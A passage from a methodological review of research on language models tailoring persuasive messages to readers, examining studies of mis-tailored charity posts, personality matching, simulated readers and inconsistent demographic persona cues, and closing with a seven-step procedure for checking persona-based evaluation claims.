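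*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Only one of the estimates, from the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, involved personalised messages, so the analysis provides little evidence on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive.

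The four experiments on tailoring differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | What the model knew | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | initial opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics and politics | conversations with and without the information | change in agreement |
| Argyle and colleagues | demographics and politics | one tailored or one generic message | change in policy opinion |
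| Matz and colleagues | personality or similar characteristics | tailored and generic messages | judgements of the messages, sometimes willingness to pay |
| Salvi and colleagues | demographics | GPT-4 and human debaters | change in agreement |

Ratings of a message are only a proxy for changed minds, and sample size limits which effects an experiment can detect. The meta-analysis lists 300 participants for the comparison between personalised GPT-4 and people. Suppose an experiment splits 300 people into two equal groups and their answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is then about 2.3 points, so only a difference of at least 4.5 points would be statistically significant. That is about ten times the average gain of 0.43 points in the UK experiment. A small experiment may find a large effect that is real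 for its topic and audience, but it would almost always miss a gain that small.

### Tailoring to the wrong person

A model can have wrong information about a reader, or have accurate information but misjudge what the reader wants. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested the effect of wrong information in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, using social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw three posts by GPT-4.5 and three by human writers. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for the participant's group and one written for the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

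Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and the researchers report that falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts did raise more than generic ones. Each received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than the 11.1% for generic posts. Falsely tailored posts received 11.0%.

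These donation figures combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. The researchers suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers addressed people like themselves. That can't explain any improvement in GPT-4.5's posts, which the researchers reused from the first experiment.

In the second experiment, falsely tailored posts raised almost exactly as much in donations as generic ones, although the researchers conclude that falsely tailored messages "consistently underperformed". The penalty was clearer in participants' reactions. In both experiments, they liked GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts less than its generic ones and rated them as less persuasive.

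Whether tailoring is worth the risk depends on which of these outcomes matters. If a correctly tailored message scores *g* higher than a generic one, and a message tailored to the wrong profile scores *l* lower, tailoring helps on average only when the proportion of correct profiles exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*). The table applies this to the second experiment.

| Outcome | Generic | Correctly tailored | Falsely tailored | Correct profiles needed |
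|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus, all posts | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% | about 4% |
| Likes, GPT-4.5's posts (−1 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 | about 86% |
| Persuasiveness, GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 | no proportion is enough |

The thresholds in the last two rows are rough because those rows show no significant gain from correct tailoring. Still, the outcomes differ enough to change the decision, since someone who looked only at donations would tailor even with very poor data, while someone who looked only at ratings would never tailor.

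The false profiles were also wrong in almost every respect, whereas a real database might have the right age and gender but the wrong politics. Varying the number of wrong details would show whether one mistake is enough to put readers off.

### Personality matching and topic stereotypes

Xu and colleagues tested whether readers prefer messages that match their personality. Chinese participants read pairs of messages written by GPT-4, including the smartwatch adverts for "artistic" and "traditional" readers. They used an 11-point scale to compare which message in each pair was more persuasive, made them feel more positive about the topic, and made them more likely to act. They then completed a personality questionnaire, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low scorers on each trait.

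In the first experiment, with 189 people, a matching effect appeared for only one of the four pairs. Conscientious readers favoured the conscientious version of a flu vaccination message more strongly than less conscientious readers did. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had changed the content too much between versions, since the smartwatch advert for readers high in openness included little about what the watch did.

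In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 which points both versions had to cover, such as health monitoring, calls and mobile payment, but let the style vary. The version for open readers described paying "with a light touch at a café corner", while the other called mobile payment convenient for everyday shopping. Among 219 new participants, a matching effect now appeared for three of the four pairs, with differences between high and low scorers of about 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. The fourth pair tended in the expected direction.

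A third experiment, with 210 people and the same control over content, found matching in 16 of 18 comparisons. The 18 comparisons came from only six pairs of messages, because participants answered three similar questions about each pair.

Holding the content constant is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it caused the improvement is indirect. The first two experiments used different participants and different messages, with only one message for each version. A better test would randomly assign readers to messages whose content was either held constant or allowed to vary, and use many messages of each kind.

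The researchers also found that readers shared expectations about how a message on a given topic should sound. They generally preferred the outgoing version of a music festival advert and the warm version of a disaster appeal, whatever their own personality. Xu and colleagues call these expectations topic stereotypes.

A topic stereotype can make tailoring pointless even when personality matching is real. If extraverts strongly prefer the outgoing festival advert and introverts prefer it only slightly, the difference counts as a matching effect, but the organiser should still send everyone the outgoing version.

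Let *m* be the average reader's lean towards the more popular version, and *d* the gap in that lean between high and low scorers, both in standard deviations. If the two groups are the same size, their averages are *m* + *d*/2 and *m* − *d*/2. The group with the lower average prefers the other version only if *d* is greater than 2*m*. The table shows how large *d* would have to be in the third experiment.

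| Topic | More popular version | Average lean, *m* | Gap needed, 2*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music festival | high extraversion | 0.65–0.74 | 1.30–1.48 |
| Disaster donations | high agreeableness | 0.49–0.52 | 0.98–1.04 |
| Photography workshop | high openness | 0.31–0.35 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Toys in sealed "blind boxes" | low conscientiousness | 0.18–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |

The largest gap for any topic was 0.68. For the festival and the donations, both groups must therefore have preferred the same version on average. Tailoring would have given one group the less appealing message. It could have helped more with the blind boxes or bottled water, where readers had no clear shared preference.

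None of the three experiments included a generic message, so even a strong matching effect would not show that a tailored message persuades better than a good generic one. Participants also saw both versions side by side, which makes differences in style easy to notice, whereas a voter or customer normally sees only one. The side-by-side comparison may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found frequent effects of style while Argyle and colleagues, who measured opinions after a single message, found no clear gain. The samples also differed, as most of the Chinese participants were in their twenties and almost all had a degree.

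### Simulated readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a model to play the reader. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this practice on data from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the user's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the user and judged each reply separately.

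The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. We can also measure their agreement with the users by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Some of this error may come from the difficulty of the task. A stranger reading the same posts might also struggle to predict what changed someone's mind, and a persuaded user might not have marked every reply that helped. Having people make the same predictions would give a fairer benchmark. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the users, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

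Real and simulated users differed partly in how they responded to rhetoric. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of real users but 24% of simulated ones, on average. The comparison covers about 60 replies, so the gap could be several points larger or smaller. Appeals to credibility also had more effect on the models than on real users. A test with simulated readers might therefore favour a message that cites experts over one that appeals to emotion.

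The wording of the role also affected how easy the audience seemed to persuade. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the user, it often accepted arguments that had failed in reality, but when it predicted the user's reaction as an observer, it often rejected arguments that had worked.

The simulated users in that test judged one reply at a time. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies whole conversations with PersuasionTrace, a system that records the listener's belief after each message. The paper compares ordinary simulated listeners with one built on a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. For example, a message that convinces this listener that short videos reduce attention spans may also make the listener more likely to believe that social media makes people stupid.

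To see whether the listeners responded to argument quality, the researchers included a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. This repetition moved the ordinary simulated listener 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved its belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 barely moved it. Repetition moved the Bayesian listener 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did.

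The ranking of the persuaders also depended on the listener. With the ordinary listener, repetition ranked second of six persuaders, ahead of four current commercial or open models. It ranked first when the researchers described the belief network in the listener's prompt, and last with the Bayesian listener. A claim that one model persuades anxious or conservative readers better than another could therefore depend on how the researcher simulated those readers.

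The evidence that the Bayesian listener resembles people is mixed. GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness on average, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary listener's, but a model's impression of human behaviour itself needs checking. The researchers also tested how closely each listener matched a real person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener, 0.145 for the ordinary one and 0.151 for another human. These differences are too small to favour either kind of simulation. People did not face the persuader that only repeated itself, so the assumption that they would resist it is reasonable but untested.

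Describing a particular person to the model does not reliably solve these problems. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used the records of about 2,600 Americans who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs. They gave two small open models up to eight facts about each person, such as age, income and religion, and asked for that person's answers to 31 questions.

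| Model | Correct answers, no description | Correct answers, with description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random answers would have been correct 27.3% of the time, so the models predicted Americans' opinions better than chance, but the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. The descriptions mainly changed whose opinions the models got wrong. For Llama, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those on medium incomes. A larger model might use the descriptions better. The survey also measured existing opinions, and a model could predict these correctly without being able to predict what would change them.

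### When the writer and the reader share a stereotype

Simulated readers are especially risky for testing tailored messages, because the model that writes the message and the model that reads it may have learned the same stereotype. If both associate anxious people with fear appeals, the first writes a frightening message for an anxious reader, and the second, playing that reader, rates it as convincing. The test then appears to show that tailoring works, whether or not anxious people respond that way.

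The table gives invented changes in opinion, in points.

| Reader | Calm message | Frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, calm | 10 | 6 |
| Simulated, anxious | 6 | 10 |
| Real, calm | 8 | 8 |
| Real, anxious | 8 | 8 |

The matching message gains 4 points each time with simulated readers but nothing with real readers, and running more simulations would not reveal the difference.

Using a model from another company may not fix this, since models tend to agree with one another more than with people. Making simulated listeners update their beliefs more realistically doesn't fix it either. Moore and colleagues gave each Bayesian listener a type that responds only to logic, only to emotion or only to authority, so a test of whether emotional appeals suit emotional listeners would have its answer built in. A judge that can see the reader's profile, as in Ψ-Bench, gives the same stereotype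 a third way to affect the results.

None of these studies measured how much a shared stereotype inflates the apparent benefit of tailoring. Researchers could measure this with the charity posts by describing each of the 24 groups to a model, having it rate the same posts, and comparing its ratings with the human participants' ratings. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored posts 0.01 points lower than its generic ones. If simulated readers rated the tailored posts half a point higher than the generic ones, almost all of that gain would come from the simulation.

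The human-written posts would help to identify why simulated readers might exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. Human readers rated the correctly tailored ones 0.13 points higher than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. If simulated readers exaggerated the benefit equally for posts by people and by GPT-4.5, they would probably be too responsive to any sign of tailoring. If they exaggerated it mainly for GPT-4.5's posts, a stereotype shared by GPT-4.5 and the model simulating the readers would be the more likely explanation.

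## How far a persona-based evaluation can be trusted

A persona-based evaluation can show how a model reacts to a particular phrase, such as "my female coworker". It is weaker evidence of how the model writes for women in general, because a name, a pronoun or a past conversation may give a different result. The largest comparisons of these persona cues tested advice rather than persuasive messages, but the problems they found could also affect a study of rhetoric.

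### Six ways to describe the same person

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested ten personas, each defined by a gender, an age group, or a race or ethnicity. They conveyed each persona in six ways:

- a statement in the user's message, such as "I identify as female";
- a similar statement in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a company gives the model before a conversation;
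- a name in the user's message;
- a name in the system prompt;
- a real conversation between a chatbot and a person from the group;
- a conversation in which a language model had played such a person.

Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, responded to 1,666 requests. Most asked for advice on health, law, benefits or salaries, or for a judgement on a political question, a medical claim or a personal dispute. The rest asked for texts about political issues. Each cue had five versions for each persona, with different wordings, names or conversations, and the researchers collected three replies to every prompt. The total, including a baseline without a persona, was more than 10.5 million replies.

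The correlation between any two cues was between 0.91 and 0.96, which suggests that the choice of cue hardly matters. But the researchers also tested whether the average answers differed between genders, age groups or racial groups on each of the eight tasks, which made 24 comparisons for each cue. The table shows the results for three of the six cues.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
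|---|---|
| Statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Real conversation | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

A study that used only explicit statements would have found differences between groups almost everywhere, while one that used only names in the system prompt would have found almost none. Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Real conversations showed differences in nine comparisons, and another cue showed exactly the same differences in only two of them.

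### Why a high correlation can hide a reversal

The cues can correlate strongly and still lead to different conclusions because most of the variation in the answers comes from the questions. Suppose a model recommends a doctor to the following percentages of users.

| Invented symptom | Women, stated gender | Men, stated gender | Women, name | Men, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 96 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
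| Long-lasting cough | 72 | 66 | 66 | 72 |
| Headache | 40 | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| Mild cold | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| **Average** | **55** | **50** | **50** | **55** |

Stating the gender makes the model send women to the doctor more often than men, while giving a name has the opposite effect. Yet Spearman's correlation between the results for the two cues is about 0.90, because under both cues the model often sends people to the doctor for chest pain and rarely for a cold. To find the reversal, a researcher has to subtract the men's figure from the women's for each symptom and compare these gaps across the two cues.

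The number of significant differences can also mislead, because it doesn't show how large they are. For a task with 500 questions, each persona received about 52,500 replies per cue. If a test treats all of these as independent, a difference of less than one percentage point can be significant.

The replies were not really independent, though, because only five conversations represented each persona and the researchers did not control their topics. If one of the women had chatted about her pets and none of the men had, that topic could cause a difference that looks like an effect of gender. The result of 9 in 24 for real conversations is therefore less certain than the number of replies suggests. Using 50 conversations per persona, with fewer questions after each, would make the result more reliable without increasing the total number of replies.

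### What else a cue tells the model

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at the same time. They asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, legal or salary advice in 14.8 million prompts. The prompts conveyed race and gender through statements, names and past conversations. For race, the prompts also used African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans.

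The researchers subtracted the model's answer without a cue from its answer to the same question with one, which removes most of the variation between questions. The resulting changes had a correlation of only about 0.66 between different cues for the same racial group, but 0.98 between different races with the same cue. The way a prompt conveyed race therefore affected the answers more than which race it conveyed. Both correlations may be somewhat too high, because random errors in the shared baseline push both sets of changes in the same direction.

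In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues showed clear racial differences in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. Using a single cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but the choice of cue can change the direction of the difference a study finds.

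A model may not connect a persona cue with the intended group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9–36% from names (depending on the list), about 10% from dialect, and less than 2% from past conversations. If changing the name doesn't change the model's responses, the model may treat the groups alike, or it may not have associated the names with them.

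Cues can also affect answers without any such guess. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have responded to the grammar or the informal tone.

Past conversations also introduce a topic. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice after real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. Models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about looking for work. Younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps explain their slightly lower recommendations,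 even if the model never inferred their age.

Topic explains only part of the difference in Gemma 3's recommendations between users. The recommendations differed by about $1,680 on average between two users who had discussed different topics, and by about $1,500 between two who had discussed the same one. The 22 topics were broad, so narrower ones might explain more.

These three studies support one another less than their size suggests, because they all use questions from the same benchmark and real conversations from the same dataset. Different questions might produce more or fewer reversals.

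### The dispute over system prompts

Weeber and colleagues found that personas had a stronger effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, had reported the opposite. They told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups and asked them to describe each group. The descriptions varied more in how negative they were when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

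However, the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The user message contained only "I am" and the identity, while the system prompt identified the user and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could explain the system prompt's stronger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally, as drawing on both left and right, when the user message did.

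Some models responded as if they belonged to the group, with openings such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". In those cases, the prompt was meant to describe the audience but may have assigned the persona to the model instead.

Weeber and colleagues used much more similar wording in the two positions, so their comparison is better evidence about position. But they mostly measured average answers to closed questions, whereas Neumann and colleagues measured the range between the most and least negative descriptions of a group, which depends on two extreme replies out of 50.

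GPT-4o mini is the only model that both teams tested. For explicit identities, Neumann and colleagues found almost no difference between the positions in that model (−0.003, compared with 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The disagreement could therefore come from the models, the wording or the measure. Running both wordings in both positions on the same models would show how much the wording matters. Until then, studies of audience conditioning should report where they placed the description and avoid general claims about which position is stronger.

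### What carries over to persuasive messages

Most of these experiments recorded a "yes", a "no" or a number. A model could give every user the same answer and still write more warmly to some of them. In the only open-ended task used by Weeber and colleagues, models wrote about political issues, and a model judge scored the position of each text, not its style. Those scores differed significantly in 3 of 18 comparisons. The experiments therefore don't show how often the choice of cue would change a model's rhetoric, but they do give researchers a reason to check.

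The personas also described the user, but a persuasive message is often meant for someone else. This affects how well the results generalize, because the most natural cue depends on the situation.

| Who the message is for | What the model would usually see |
|---|---|
| A colleague of the user | a name, "she" or "he", perhaps an email from the colleague |
| A group of voters or customers | an explicit description, such as "women over 65" |
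| The user, in a conversation with a chatbot | earlier messages, a name, facts stored in the chatbot's memory |

Weeber and colleagues call real conversations their most natural cue and warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much models personalise. This warning applies well to a chatbot that has to infer whom it is talking to, but less to a campaign that asks for an advert aimed at older women, because the model would then receive an explicit description.

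A message to a colleague is somewhere in between. The user has good reason to mention the reader, and "my female coworker" is plausible, but "Can you help me write to Anna? She…" is probably more common. Likewise, most people would write "my sister" rather than "my female sibling". The less common wording draws attention to gender, which could make the model respond to it more strongly.

This problem is worse for personality. The template with 600 prompts names the reader's trait and its level, but someone asking for help with an email is more likely to write "my boss worries about everything". An experiment could include several such descriptions, once people have confirmed that each conveys the intended trait.

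Tests that state a person's identity explicitly can underestimate how much a model responds to it. Dialect sometimes changed answers more than a statement of race did, so a model that ignores "my female coworker" might still respond to the style of an email she wrote.

### Questionnaire scores and generated text

Some researchers check a persona by having the model complete a psychological questionnaire. If a model told to be a young woman answers as young women do, the persona seems to work. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such scores match what a model is likely to write.

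Researchers gave seven open models eight demographic personas and a 40-item questionnaire about values such as security and power. They also used 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked many of these replies to particular values by asking people which replies resembled their own thinking. The researchers built a second profile of each model's values from how likely it was to produce each reply.

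They then compared the changes each persona caused in the model's values with differences between groups in a large European survey. The table shows the cosine similarity, where 1 means the model's values shifted in the same direction as the human group's, 0 means the shifts were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite.

| Persona | Questionnaire | Likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
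| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **−0.03** |

The models' questionnaire answers mostly shifted as a human group's would, but on average the models' likely replies did not. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values of a demographic group.

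One reason may be that what the questionnaires measure is obvious. Models could usually identify the value or trait behind a questionnaire item, but almost never the one behind a realistic reply. When the researchers replaced obvious personality items, such as "is talkative", with descriptions of behaviour, the models' answers to items about the same trait became much less consistent.

In the last column, the figures for men and women are almost exact opposites, as are those for the two political personas and, roughly, those for education. The average hides this pattern. It would occur if both personas in a pair moved the replies in the same direction. Men's and women's values differ from the average in opposite ways, so the same shift would move replies toward one group's values and away from the other's. Having any persona may therefore have changed the replies more than the persona's content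 did. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one, instead of each with no persona, would cancel any shared shift and show whether a gender-specific effect remained.

The test is also limited because it scored fixed replies that the models might never have written, and it assigned the persona to the model instead of describing a reader. It still gives good reason not to treat a questionnaire as a substitute for testing with messages. A model that can describe what a neurotic person is like may not use that knowledge when it writes to one, and a simulated reader that scores high on neuroticism may not respond to messages as neurotic people do.

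### A procedure for checking a claim

The seven steps below can be used to plan an evaluation or to judge a published one.

| Step | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the claim | Evidence about one thing, such as style, supports a claim about another, such as changed minds |
| 2. Vary the cue and its wording | The effect of one phrase looks like an effect of the audience |
| 3. Repeat each prompt | Random variation looks like adaptation |
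| 4. Use two kinds of measure | A quirk of a word list or a judge looks like a change in rhetoric |
| 5. Separate the topics | Opposite effects cancel out, or one topic produces the whole result |
| 6. Report refusals for each audience | Missing messages create or hide a difference |
| 7. Check on people | Models that share a stereotype confirm one another's judgement |

Pauli and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested use more emotional and communal language for women and more direct and agentic language for men, which is a good claim to test.

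A clear claim specifies whose persona the prompt describes, what kind of text the model writes, the comparison and the outcome measured. In this paper, the persona is the reader's, the texts are short messages and political arguments, and the outcome is style, not whether anyone is persuaded. The paper's claim meets this standard, but a headline such as "AI knows how to persuade women" would not.

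The evaluation's weakest point is that every prompt conveys gender with the word "female" or "male". The results may therefore show how models react to these labels, rather than how they write to a woman whose gender is clear from her name. Varying the cue and its wording would help separate the two.

A follow-up could use three cues: "my female coworker", "my coworker Anna", and "my coworker" followed by "her" later in the request. With 150 requests, two genders and two replies to each prompt, this would take 1,800 replies per model. Adding a version of each request that doesn't reveal the gender would take another 300. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so the experiment should use many names and match them on these traits as far as possible. The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the gender from each name. If the replies don't differ by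 gender, they can then check whether the model had simply failed to infer it from the names.

If the gap appears with all three cues, the claim about women and men is much stronger. If it appears only with "female" and "male", the claim should cover only explicit labels.

A study should run each prompt more than once, because one reply per version supports a claim only about the average request. It should also publish its prompts, model versions and settings so that others can repeat it. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) reviewed 27 articles that used language models to create personas. Only eight disclosed settings such as temperature, and only six used more than one model. Pauli and colleagues, by contrast, used 13 models.

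A persona-based evaluation should use two kinds of measure, because they can disagree even about something as simple as warmth. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), eight models gave advice on personal problems in two ways. They either wrote in one of 12 languages, with the reply then translated into English, or answered in English in the role of a native speaker of that language. According to LIWC, the role-played advice contained more positive words and more words about affiliation. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, found it less attentive to the recipient's feelings and relationships. Used alone, the two measures would have suggested opposite conclusions about whether the role made the advice more caring.

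In the gender experiment, the human annotations support the judge's findings only on the broad contrast between warm and practical language, so the evidence for other differences, such as in appeals to authority, is weaker.

Most topics have too few requests to give separate results. Someone who wants to know how a model writes to women about pensions, for example, would need a new test with many requests about pensions.

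A persona-based evaluation should report refusals for each audience. Because of refusals, "all models" refers to 13 models for messages and only ten for arguments. Separate refusal counts for the female and male versions would show whether the models were more reluctant to write for one of them.

People judged the tone of the texts, which is the right way to check a claim about style. Testing whether the adaptation works would require women and men to read both versions, and simulated readers could not replace them.

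These checks narrow the claim. When a request labels the reader as female or male, the tested models that comply write, on average, slightly warmer texts for women and slightly more practical ones for men. The first follow-up should test whether this still happens when the request gives only a name, such as "Anna" or "Tom".
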